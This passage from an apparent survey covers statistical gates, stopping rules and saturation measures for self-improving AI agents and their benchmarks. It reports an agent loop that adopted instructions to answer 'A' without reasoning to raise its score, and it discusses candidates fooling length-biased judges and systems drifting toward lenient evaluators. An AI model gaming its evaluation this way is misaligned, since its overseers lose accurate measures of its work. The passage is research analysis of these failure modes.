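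### Guarantees for a whole run

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) bounds the chance that a whole run contains even one false acceptance. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test and spreads one error budget over all the candidates it tests. For example, it can test the k-th candidate at a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], because these levels never add up to more than 0.05, however long the run lasts. At these levels, with PACE's λ of 0.5, the first candidate would need 10 straight wins, the second 12 and the tenth 19. Failed attempts use up budget too, and restarting the agent must not reset the count.

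To test SGM where the right answers were known, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs that tuned a numerical integration routine. When a candidate only had to look better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement, compared with none under SGM. SGM raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7% but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at the 5% level, without a whole-run budget, also prevented every error and used slightly fewer evaluations than SGM.

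In a second set of simulations, 3% to 4% of runs with candidate-by-candidate testing contained a false acceptance. SGM reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%, but its final score was lower in all four settings. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. A whole-run guarantee is therefore more valuable when a false acceptance would do damage than when it would only add a useless instruction.

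*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM. The paper's gate spreads its budget over an unlimited number of edits to an agent's harness, logs each decision for later audit, and subtracts an allowance for how far an edit shifts the reward distribution. The statistical components have published proofs, but Sengupta leaves their combined guarantee as a conjecture because the agent produces both the edits and the data that the gate uses to judge them.

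The experiments provide little evidence about how well this gate selects edits. In its only test run, on 52 software issues, it accepted no edits, and Sengupta left it out of the full system because each round took about 90 minutes. That run solved 36 issues, compared with 29 in a control run with effectively the same configuration. A greedy gate comparing the two runs would have counted the seven-issue difference as an improvement.

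*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate that allows some false acceptances but limits their expected share of all accepted changes. TRUST uses an e-process like PACE's and relaxes its threshold as acceptances accumulate. A language model helps decide how much of the error budget to allocate to each candidate, but the guarantee holds even if the model's judgments are poor.

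The formal guarantee is loose. With the experiments' settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the true score by ten points or more. The measured results were much better. Across three benchmarks and two models, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted brought no improvement on the test set, compared with 45.59% for the greedy gate. The table averages over these six combinations.

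| Gate | Accepted changes with no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| SGM with Hoeffding's bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM with Bernstein's bound | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The greedy gate finished close to TRUST and ahead of PACE, although nearly half of the changes it accepted were useless or harmful. It made up for much of the damage by accepting far more of the real improvements. But in one setting, its true score fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak, whereas TRUST's average drop never exceeded 0.3 points.

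SGM accepted almost no changes, partly because of the statistical bounds Gao and colleagues used with it. With 200 validation examples and a 5% error budget split evenly over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's bound would require an observed gain of about 25 points to accept a change. The betting and exact paired tests that Wu and colleagues use in their experiments can be more sensitive, so the comparison may understate what SGM can do.

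TRUST draws on the same validation examples in every round. Its guarantee holds only if a harmful candidate's results on previously used examples are inflated by no more than a fixed allowance, which the user sets by hand. On one benchmark, 23.3% of accepted changes brought no improvement when the allowance was zero, 10% at the default value and none at three times the default. Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating the right value from data.

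### Gains that break solved items

A candidate can score higher on average than the incumbent while losing abilities the incumbent had. With 12 wins and 10 losses, it gains two items overall but fails ten that the incumbent solved. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in SkillOpt, a system that improves an agent by editing a document of working instructions. With the model DeepSeek-V4 and SkillOpt's greedy gate, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the already solved items on OfficeQA and 36.5% on a set of advanced mathematics questions, but only 2.5% in a simulated household.

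SAGE, a replacement gate, counts wins and losses separately and can give losses more weight. It accepts an edit only if wins exceed losses after weighting, the result is unlikely to be due to luck under a binomial test, and the share of broken items stays below a cap. If a loss counts twice as much as a win, the candidate must win more than two thirds of its discordant pairs for its wins to outweigh its losses.

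Across five benchmarks and four models, SAGE reduced the share of broken items in 19 of 20 cases and had the highest final score in all 20. It improved on SkillOpt by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing wins and losses item by item, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of these points.

Some of the apparent damage may be noise, which a second run of the unchanged incumbent would reveal. SAGE also reuses its validation set, and Wang and colleagues state that SAGE's error guarantee covers only a single comparison.

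### The cost in missed improvements

A gate that requires strong evidence rejects many real improvements, especially small ones. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted gain to about 18 points, PACE obtained 14 of them. The greedy gate obtained all 18, but 17% of the changes it adopted were harmful.

Detecting smaller gains takes far more data. Suppose a candidate fixes 10% of tasks and breaks another 5%, for a real gain of five points. It wins two thirds of its discordant pairs. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm of its wealth grows by about 0.039 per pair on average, so it takes about 76 discordant pairs to reach 20. Since only 15% of items produce such a pair, the gate needs around 500 items. The best λ for this candidate, 1/3, would still require about 350.

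PACE's fixed bet also disadvantages candidates that win only slightly more often than they lose. At λ = 0.5, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of its discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but PACE would accept it less than half the time, even with unlimited items. Wu and colleagues avoided relying on one bet in their integration experiment by dividing the starting wealth equally among four values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.75, and summing the resulting wealth.

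The whole-run budget makes small gains even harder to detect. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, using at most 512 comparisons. Their simulated gate, with a fixed bet of 0.2, would accept it 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth candidate. No valid test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time at that stricter level.

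A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a candidate was bad. The agent can make rejections more informative by recording each candidate's wins, losses and final wealth. A rejection with seven wins and no losses suggests that the test set was too small, while one with three wins and nine losses suggests that the candidate was worse. The agent needs a separate rule for deciding when repeated rejections should end the run.

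### Noise and a wrong verifier

These gates protect against chance, but they measure success by the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier's errors are random and J is positive, the gate mostly needs more items.

Systematic errors can defeat the gate. If a judge gives longer answers higher marks, a candidate that merely writes more can win eight times in a row and pass. The statistical guarantee still holds, because the candidate really is better at getting high marks from that judge. Adding items only makes the gate more likely to accept it. Wu and colleagues say that SGM cannot repair a misspecified objective or a changed evaluator, so they place the evaluator, access to test data and the error budget where no candidate can alter them.

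*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accounts for the verifier's error in its acceptance rule. The gate subtracts two amounts from the measured gain: a margin for sampling noise and an upper bound on how much the verifier may overstate the gain. It accepts a candidate only if the result reaches a minimum useful improvement. If the measured gain is six points, the sampling margin three and the bound on verifier error four, the result is −1 and the gate rejects the candidate. More test items can reduce the sampling margin, but reducing the bound on verifier error requires comparing the verifier's scores with trusted ones, such as those from an audit set.

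## Rules for stopping the whole loop or changing its tests

A gate accepts or rejects one candidate at a time, and a rejection doesn't settle whether another round is worth running. If one proposal in ten is a real improvement, there is still a 35% chance that none of the next ten will be.

An agent has to combine evidence from several rounds to decide whether to end the run. It also has to choose which version to return, because the latest may be worse than an earlier one.

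### Two older stopping problems

Change-point detection means noticing, while data are still arriving, that a process has changed. A standard method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose a machine should put 500 grams of cereal in each box, and an average of 496 grams would mean that it needs repair. The inspector picks a reference value halfway between the two, 498, and updates a running total S after each box of weight x:

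S ← max(0, S + 498 − x)

While the machine works, the total keeps falling back to zero. Once the average drops to 496 grams, the total grows by about two grams per box, and the inspector stops the machine when the total passes a limit such as 20. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push the total far below zero and hide a later fault. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real faults.

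Futility rules end a clinical trial early when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to completion. Partway through, statisticians calculate the conditional power, which is the chance that the final result will be significant given the data so far, and may recommend stopping if it falls below a limit such as 10% or 20%. Conditional power depends heavily on what they assume about the remaining patients. For example, a trial might be designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect its designers hope for, and have a test statistic of 0.5 halfway through, when the final analysis requires 1.96. Its conditional power is about 4% if the remaining patients respond like the first half, but about 51% if the drug works as well in them as the designers hoped.

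Forecasting is harder for an improvement loop than for a trial of a single drug because the loop tests a new candidate in every round. Past results predict future ones only if the agent's proposals stay similar in quality.

### How the restart detector works

Yin and colleagues base a stopping rule for self-improving agents on CUSUM. The rule needs only the item-by-item results that the gate already collects, so it can run alongside an existing system.

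The user first sets ε, the smallest average gain per round that would justify continuing. With ε = 0.01, candidates must beat the incumbent by one percentage point on average. For each test item, X is +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if they tie. The detector then runs an e-process like PACE's, but it bets against the candidates and counts ties:

W ← W · [1 + λ(ε − X)]

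The wealth W grows when candidates do not achieve a gain of ε. The bet λ is at most 0.5, and in the main experiments it adapts to the results of earlier rounds.

A process that starts in round 1 can lose almost all its wealth while the agent is still improving. With λ = 0.5, a candidate that wins 20 of 100 items and ties on the rest would reduce the wealth from 1 to about two millionths. The process would then need about 2,660 ties to return to 1. The detector therefore starts a new process with a wealth of 1 in every round and keeps the older ones running. It raises the alarm when any of them reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

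With a fixed bet, the agent can follow the largest wealth M with a single update per round, which works like CUSUM's floor at zero:

M ← max(M, 1) · (the product of this round's factors)

After an alarm, the detector estimates the change point as the round when the process with the most wealth began. Processes that began earlier lost wealth to real improvements, and those that began later missed some of the evidence. The agent returns the version it had just before the change point.

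If every candidate has an expected gain of at least ε, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, or 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. Each process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, but a new process starts every round, so the guarantee allows frequent false alarms in runs of 40 rounds. The proof also assumes that a candidate's results on different items are independent.

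### How long a plateau takes to detect

Suppose every candidate gets exactly the same results as the incumbent. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, each tie multiplies the wealth by 1.005. The number of ties needed to reach 20 is

log(20) / log(1.005) ≈ 600.6

so the alarm comes after 601 item comparisons. With 100 items per round, six rounds bring the wealth to 19.94, just short of the threshold, and the seventh sets off the alarm. The imaginary agent with 40 tests would need 16 rounds. Halving ε to 0.005 doubles the requirement to 1,200 comparisons. Since 0.5 is the largest bet the method allows, no other choice of λ detects a run of ties sooner.

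Noise can make detection much slower. At these settings, a loss multiplies the wealth by 1.505 and a win by 0.505, so one of each leaves only 76% of it, and recovering takes about 55 ties. If more than about 3.5% of items flip, with equal numbers of wins and losses, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. A smaller bet helps, but at the 11.5% flip rate that WatchPoint reported for web development tasks, detection would take nearly 7,000 comparisons on average, or about 70 rounds of 100 items, even with the best fixed bet of about 0.09.

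Candidates that make things worse trigger the alarm much faster. With λ = 0.5, a single candidate that breaks seven of 100 items and fixes none would bring the wealth to about 28 and end the run.

### Savings and weaker results

Yin and colleagues tested the detector mainly with SkillOpt, the system that edits a document of working instructions. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the detector raised the alarm in round 4 of a planned 40. It put the change point at round 2 and returned the version from round 1. Stopping in round 4 used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run. The returned version answered 82.43% of 1,400 unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the version that the full run selected.

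The table gives results for all models and benchmarks with a test on unseen items. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OfficeQA contains questions about documents.

| Benchmark and model | Stopped in round | Tokens saved | Returned version | Full run | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) |
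| SearchQA, Qwen3-32B | 12 of 40 | 75.3% | 73.14% | 72.93% | +0.21 (−1.45 to 1.88) |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 40 | 68.9% | 80.07% | 81.07% | −1.00 (−2.08 to 0.08) |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 8 of 40 | 84.5% | 94.20% | 95.80% | −1.60 (−3.35 to 0.15) |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 of 40 | 92.6% | 94.60% | 95.80% | −1.20 (−2.86 to 0.46) |
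| OfficeQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

Every interval includes zero, but five of the seven differences are negative, including all three on GSM8K. Early stopping probably lowered GSM8K scores by about a point, which may be a good trade for a tenth of the computation. The OfficeQA result is weak evidence either way because its interval is 15 points wide.

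The detector correctly raised no alarm on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11.

Stopping early had a side benefit on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark with only 18 validation items in this experiment. In round 16 of the full run, SkillOpt accepted instructions that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning, because A was often the correct option. The detector had already raised its alarm in round 8 and would have returned the version from round 1, but it had not detected the trick itself. If the agent had found the trick in round 3, the detector would have counted the jump in the score as progress and a reason to continue.

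Ties alone could not have triggered the alarm on LiveMath or OfficeQA. That would have taken 601 ties, and the wealthiest process included at most 126 comparisons on LiveMath and 96 on OfficeQA. The candidates must therefore have lost to the incumbent on some items, so the detector was mostly measuring how bad the recent proposals were.

A gate discards bad proposals, so an agent can keep improving even when its average proposal lowers the score. Suppose nine of every ten candidates lower the score by two points and the tenth raises it by ten. The average change is −0.8 points per round, well below ε = 0.01, yet the agent gains ten points every ten rounds by keeping only the good candidate. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover such a run, because it requires every candidate to have an expected gain of at least ε. For an agent that makes many wild guesses, a rule based on how often large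 gains appear would fit better than one based on the average gain.

### Patience, novelty and the agent's own judgment

A simpler rule is patience, which stops the run when a held-out score has not improved for a set number of rounds and returns the best version so far. Yin and colleagues do not compare their detector with it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests patience on six methods that train a model on questions and answers it generates itself. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on competition mathematics rose, leveled off and then fell with all six.

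They also propose a rule that needs no held-out answers. After each round, a small language model trains on the text of that round's questions and answers. The small model then scores the next round's text by how poorly it predicts each token, on average. If D_t is the text from round t and ℓ is this prediction cost under the model trained on round t − 1, the "learnable information gain" is

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

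When C_t is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one did not. If the small model matched the earlier text perfectly, C_t would equal the divergence between the two rounds' text distributions plus the change in how varied the text is. The rule stops training when C_t stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

| Which version the rule returns | Average accuracy over six methods |
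|---|---|
| Last round | 39.01% |
| Information gain | 46.32% |
| Patience of two rounds | 47.01% |
| Best version in hindsight | 47.15% |

Patience matched or beat information gain with every method, but its advantage was small and it requires problems with trusted answers. Information gain gave an early warning, dropping below its threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

That warning depends on how new the text is, not how good it is, so a loop that produced new nonsense in every round would keep C_t high. Wang and colleagues did not test the rule with a learned verifier, which a model might learn to fool. When they switched a run from mathematics to programming and kept the old small model, the warning came two rounds after the peak. After they retrained the small model on the first programming round, the warning again came one round before the peak.

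Patience worked well here partly because these methods have no gate. Each round produces a new model, so the held-out score can fall when training does harm. With a gate, patience means counting consecutive rejections. If one proposal in ten is good, a patience of two rounds would end 81% of runs before the first improvement.

Another option is to let the agent decide when it is finished. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) had language models choose code transformations to speed up programs, which a compiler checked and timed. The models could end the session with a command, but they often did so too early, after a large gain or several failures. Prompting them to continue generally improved the result. The study used older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the finding may not hold for current agents.

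Failures were a poor reason to stop in that setting, because 64% of proposed transformations were invalid or illegal. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the typical speedup still rose from 2.06 times after 10 attempts to 2.66 times after 30. Running five separate sessions and keeping the best program raised the speedup to 3.54 times. The separate sessions found improvements that a single session often missed, even though the timing measurements were the same. An agent that seems stuck can therefore restart from an earlier version before it concludes that no better one exists.

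### One score record, two explanations

Suppose the imaginary agent passes 38 of its 40 tests and the other two are faulty. In one case, every new candidate behaves exactly like the incumbent because the agent has run out of ideas. In another, every new candidate can repair a kind of bug that none of the 40 tests contains. Both cases produce the same score record, with 38 shared passes and two shared failures in every round.

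A rule that uses only this record must give the same result in both cases. The restart detector would stop the run in round 16, which is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. A patience rule would fail in the same way, and further rounds would only add more identical results. Yin and colleagues ask their question about a fixed dataset, so their alarm means candidates have stopped improving on those items.

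The agent needs information from outside the record to tell the two cases apart, such as a measure of how novel its proposals are. If recent proposals nearly repeat earlier ones, the agent has probably run out of ideas. If they are varied and the score is still flat, the tests are more likely to be at fault, although varied proposals can all be useless.

New tests provide more direct evidence, especially if the agent has saved its rejected candidates. It can then score them and the incumbent on harder or different items. If a rejected candidate clearly beats the incumbent on enough items to rule out luck, the old tests failed to detect an improvement.

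### Changing what the agent looks at

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents a system that changes its tests when progress stalls. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tries to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on one benchmark, the "anchor". In each round it studies the model's failures, creates or downloads training data to address them, retrains the model and scores it again. The paper argues that a plateau may reflect "an exhausted observation rather than an exhausted capability", where "observation" means the test results that guide the agent's next step.

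The system measures progress as points gained per 10,000 added training examples. It smooths this figure by giving the latest round a weight of 0.3 and the previous average 0.7. If the smoothed gain stays below 0.1 points for three rounds, the system treats the run as stalled and tries three changes in order.

The first is a finer diagnosis of the results the agent already has. When the overall score stalled on two long-document benchmarks, the agent broke the failures down by type and found that 31% of answers ran past the length limit. Some of the added training examples lacked written reasoning, and mixing them with examples that included it had left the model prone to rambling. After the agent rewrote those examples to include reasoning, the share of overlong answers fell to 8%, and the score on one benchmark rose from 87.20 to 90.33.

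If that brings no new insight, the agent adds harder items. It chooses the hardest group on which a separate reference model still succeeds between 20% and 60% of the time. This avoids items that are already too easy and items so hard that every version fails. As a last step, the agent adds a benchmark that tests a similar ability in a different form.

The anchor remains the target throughout, and the agent can't edit the evaluator. The system keeps new training data if it improves the score on either the anchor or the current tests, as long as the anchor score falls by no more than 0.5 points.

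In separate runs on eight benchmarks, the mean score was 73.7 with changing tests and 66.4 with the anchor score as the only feedback. Changing the tests gave a higher score on all eight, with a similar amount of added data. On four of the benchmarks, the researchers also tried three changes separately and together. The mean was 75.8 with no change, 77.4 with only finer diagnosis, 78.1 with only related tasks, 79.6 with only harder items, and 82.9 with all three.

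These are the best scores each run reached on the benchmark it was trying to improve, so both sets are probably somewhat optimistic. The published error margins come from scoring the same model repeatedly, and results from a second run of the agent might vary more. Repeated scoring alone moved the results by roughly half a point, several times the 0.1-point limit for a stall, so noise could also delay the switch to new tests.

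The anchors in this experiment could still distinguish better models from worse ones. On LongBench v2, a reading benchmark, the run with fixed feedback stalled at 55.0, and the adaptive run later reached 58.1 on the same questions. But the agent could learn little from the aggregate score about what to fix. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that new tests can give an agent ideas for improvements than that they can make up for a saturated benchmark.

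Training on harder items was useful even after the model had stopped improving on them. In one long-document task, the model must find a particular earlier reply among two, four or eight near-duplicates. Training data aimed at the eight-reply version added only 0.1 points per 10,000 examples on that version, but up to 2.1 points on the two-reply version. Data aimed at easier versions helped much less with harder ones. An agent that dropped a test as soon as its score on that test stopped rising could lose a useful source of training data.

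The method also needs a harder version of the benchmark, a related task or an informative breakdown of failures. Without any of these, the system is left with the fixed feedback it started with.

### Replacing the evaluator

Some work, such as a mathematical proof or a scientific paper, has no test suite, so the agent depends on a judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge improve during the run. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

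The run is divided into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen judge scores all the work, so the scores remain comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops challenger judges and tests them on an anchor, which here is a fixed set of work with trusted labels, such as human grades for proofs. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the current judge only if it beats that judge on the anchor.

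The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy. For a judge with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the estimate is a low percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), the distribution of accuracies compatible with that record. At the 5th percentile, a judge with nine correct verdicts out of ten gets about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second ranks higher because its record is longer. A replacement judge can still be less accurate than the old one, by up to 2η if each accuracy estimate may be off by η.

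After replacing a judge, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and their work, and rescores them only when the search returns to them. The epochs get longer as the run proceeds, which limits the amount of rescoring. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, the total rescoring is at most twice the evaluation budget.

The clearest gain came in coding, where the agent also had ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the test results. The best agent from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Each result comes from one search, and the percentages are consistent with a held-out set of as few as 28 tasks, in which case the agents would differ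 by two tasks.

Another experiment gave a similar hint by changing the tasks while keeping the scoring rule. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. One set of searches always tested the robot on flat walking, and the other added a growing obstacle. On a separate jumping task, the average score was 0.306 with the fixed test and 0.365 with the obstacle. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it, but chance could easily explain that difference.

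The evidence is weaker for work that only judges can score. In proof writing, the evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the search with a fixed judge and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. The standard errors are all above 0.4. One of the three graders was the system's own evolved judge, and without it the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08. The evolved agent also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of attempts compared with 55.0%.

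In paper writing, the average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the new papers, up from 1%, and no humans reviewed the papers. The writer got better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but the higher acceptance rates are weaker evidence that the papers themselves improved.

### How the goal can move

A system that selects its own judge could choose a lenient one. A trusted anchor limits this risk, but only for the kinds of work it contains. Its proofs and papers predate the run, and the agent may make new kinds of errors as it improves. A judge can become more accurate on the old examples while missing those errors. Repeated selection on the same anchor can also favor judges that happen to suit its items. Adding some of the agent's recent work to the anchor, with human labels, would address both problems but would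 require regular human effort.

The paper-reviewing experiment shows how a deliberate correction can change the goal. Reviewers produced by the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written papers. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind and agreed with 80% of the trusted decisions.

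The stricter reviewer was less accurate than the lenient one, and it accepted only 32% of human papers in a dataset where the true rate was 50%. The extra reward also treats every AI-written paper in the collection as deserving rejection, though nobody had checked them. Equal acceptance rates would be the right goal only if the human and AI-written papers were equally good. The change may have been sensible, but it replaced accuracy on trusted labels with a mixture of accuracy and strictness, so a new reviewer can win even if it is less accurate on those labels.

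Small losses can also add up. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* lets the anchor score fall by up to 0.5 points when the current tests improve. If each candidate is compared only with the latest version, ten such steps could lower the anchor score by five points without breaking the rule. Returning the version with the best anchor score limits the loss, and comparing every candidate with the original version too would reveal the drift sooner.

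An anchor gives the least guidance once it is saturated, because any change that raises the score on the newer tests without lowering the anchor score will pass. The newer tests then become the goal in practice. Since the agent is now choosing its own goal, it should ask a person to approve the new tests before it continues.

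## Saturation measured from benchmark records

Public benchmarks provide the longest records of tests losing their ability to distinguish between models. AI companies score each new model on the same questions, so leaderboards show when the best models' scores became too close to tell apart. Researchers have used these records to develop measures of saturation that an agent could also compute for its own tests.

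### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is and looked for features that delay it. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that OpenAI, Google and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a current leaderboard. They then added benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones, bringing the total to 60. This selection favors popular benchmarks, so the results may not apply to rarely used ones.

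By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. The number is probably higher now, because newer models have overtaken the leaders of the time, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The measure uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't separate saturation from stagnation, where scores bunch lower down. LiveBench, a broad, regularly updated benchmark, was rated almost completely saturated although its top scores were around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench still counts among the 29.

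| Property | Association with saturation | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated under two years old, 54.5% over five years old | The age trend alone is not statistically significant |
| Number of items | Larger benchmarks are less saturated | The measure itself falls as items are added |
| Expert curation | Less saturation at similar ages | Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average |
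| Private test data | No clear difference | Only four of the 60 are private |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | None from age, which is similar in both groups |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks are 16 months younger on average |

When Akhtar and colleagues analyzed the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of items had the most consistent effects on saturation. They suggest that benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimizing for a fixed target. However, the study compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it can't separate this effect from models getting better at the tasks.

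The finding on private data is weak, because a sample of four could miss a large effect. Keeping test data private makes it harder for models to memorize the answers, but a model can still become good enough to answer nearly every question correctly.

### The saturation index

Few benchmark comparisons come with an error margin. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Akhtar and colleagues' index estimates the margin from the scores themselves. For a best score s₁, a fifth-best score s₅ and an effective number of items m, it is

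SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above and very highly saturated at 0.9 or above.

They set m, the sample size used in the standard error, to the square root of the number of items, n. The usual formula uses every item, so m = n. But their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the usual formula the largest would have tiny standard errors and almost never count as saturated. The choice of m matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 400 items and the fifth scores 93%.

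| | m = √400 = 20 | m = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.5 points | 1.7 points |
| R | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Category | Very high saturation | Low saturation |

The same happens with real data. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The published index is 0.92, but counting all 500 items would lower it to 0.14.

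Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on the whole sample. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little (correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five moved about half of the benchmarks to another category. The index is therefore suitable for ranking benchmarks, but an automatic alarm has to compare one suite with a fixed threshold, and these thresholds depend on a setting chosen for convenience.

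Counting every item doesn't correct the thresholds. A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors wide to be significant at the usual 5% level, which corresponds to an index of 0.02, so the "low saturation" in the example describes two models that a standard test can't tell apart. Five equally good models would also differ by luck. If their errors were independent, their index on 400 items would typically be about 0.08 using the full item count and 0.88 using its square root.

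An agent can set its own threshold by running the unchanged incumbent five times and computing the index from those scores. If the index for five different versions is at least as high, their scores differ no more than the incumbent's do from run to run. Repeating the set of five runs several times would show how much the threshold varies.

### Breadth and headroom

The index uses only total scores, but two models with equal totals may pass different tests. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how many independent patterns such differences contain. They make a table with a row for each test, a column for each model, and a 1 or 0 for pass or fail. After subtracting each test's average, they split the remaining variation into uncorrelated patterns with a standard method, singular value decomposition. If vᵢ is the share of variation due to pattern i, the "effective dimensionality" is

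ED = 1 / Σ vᵢ²

Two equally strong patterns give an ED of 2, while one with 90% of the variation and one with 10% give 1.22.

Suites often measure fewer things than their size suggests. The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of models, have an ED of 1.7, and two of the six rank models almost identically. For 134 agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the ED is 7.9. Sha and Zhao treat this as an upper bound because pass-or-fail data inflate the figure. Their correction reduces it to about 4.

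Noise can also produce a high ED, because random results share no pattern. If N models have random results on T tests, ED is about TN/(T + N). For example, if ten versions of the imaginary agent passed or failed its 40 tests at random, ED would be about 8, similar to that of SWE-bench Verified. To rule out noise, an agent would need to shuffle each test's results among its versions, recompute ED and check that the real value is clearly different from the shuffled one.

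ED depends on the models as well as the tests. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, it falls from 29 with 153 models to 7 with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell by 28% as the average agent went from solving 25% of issues to 66%. The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 issues on which results had stayed about as varied as before, so at least part of the decline came from issues that nearly every agent now solves.

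Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, combine three measures in one score. They applied it to 158 benchmarks, using published results for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The three measures have roughly equal weight:

- Discrimination combines the spread of scores with the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2% of the observed range.
- Headroom depends mainly on how far the average score is from 100%, with stronger models counting more. A fifth of it comes from a projection 30 days ahead.
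- Adoption is the share of models with a published score, again giving stronger models more weight.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, came first with 0.68, while the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K got 0.22.

Headroom and discrimination can differ widely. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench Telecom scored 0.90 for discrimination but 0.11 for headroom, so it separated the models in the sample but left little room for better ones to score higher. An agent should track the two separately, because adding them can hide a failure. A suite on which every version scores zero can't tell the versions apart, but its perfect headroom alone would contribute 0.36, more than GSM8K's total.

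The 2% rule is also unsuitable for a small suite, because it ignores sampling error. With 40 tests, 2% of the range is always less than one test, so any difference would count as real. Adoption has no obvious meaning for an agent's private tests.

### Informative items in a saturated suite

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing, rates each question separately. In a common version, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, the chance of passing an item is

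P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or program, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing, P, rises with ability. The item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%.

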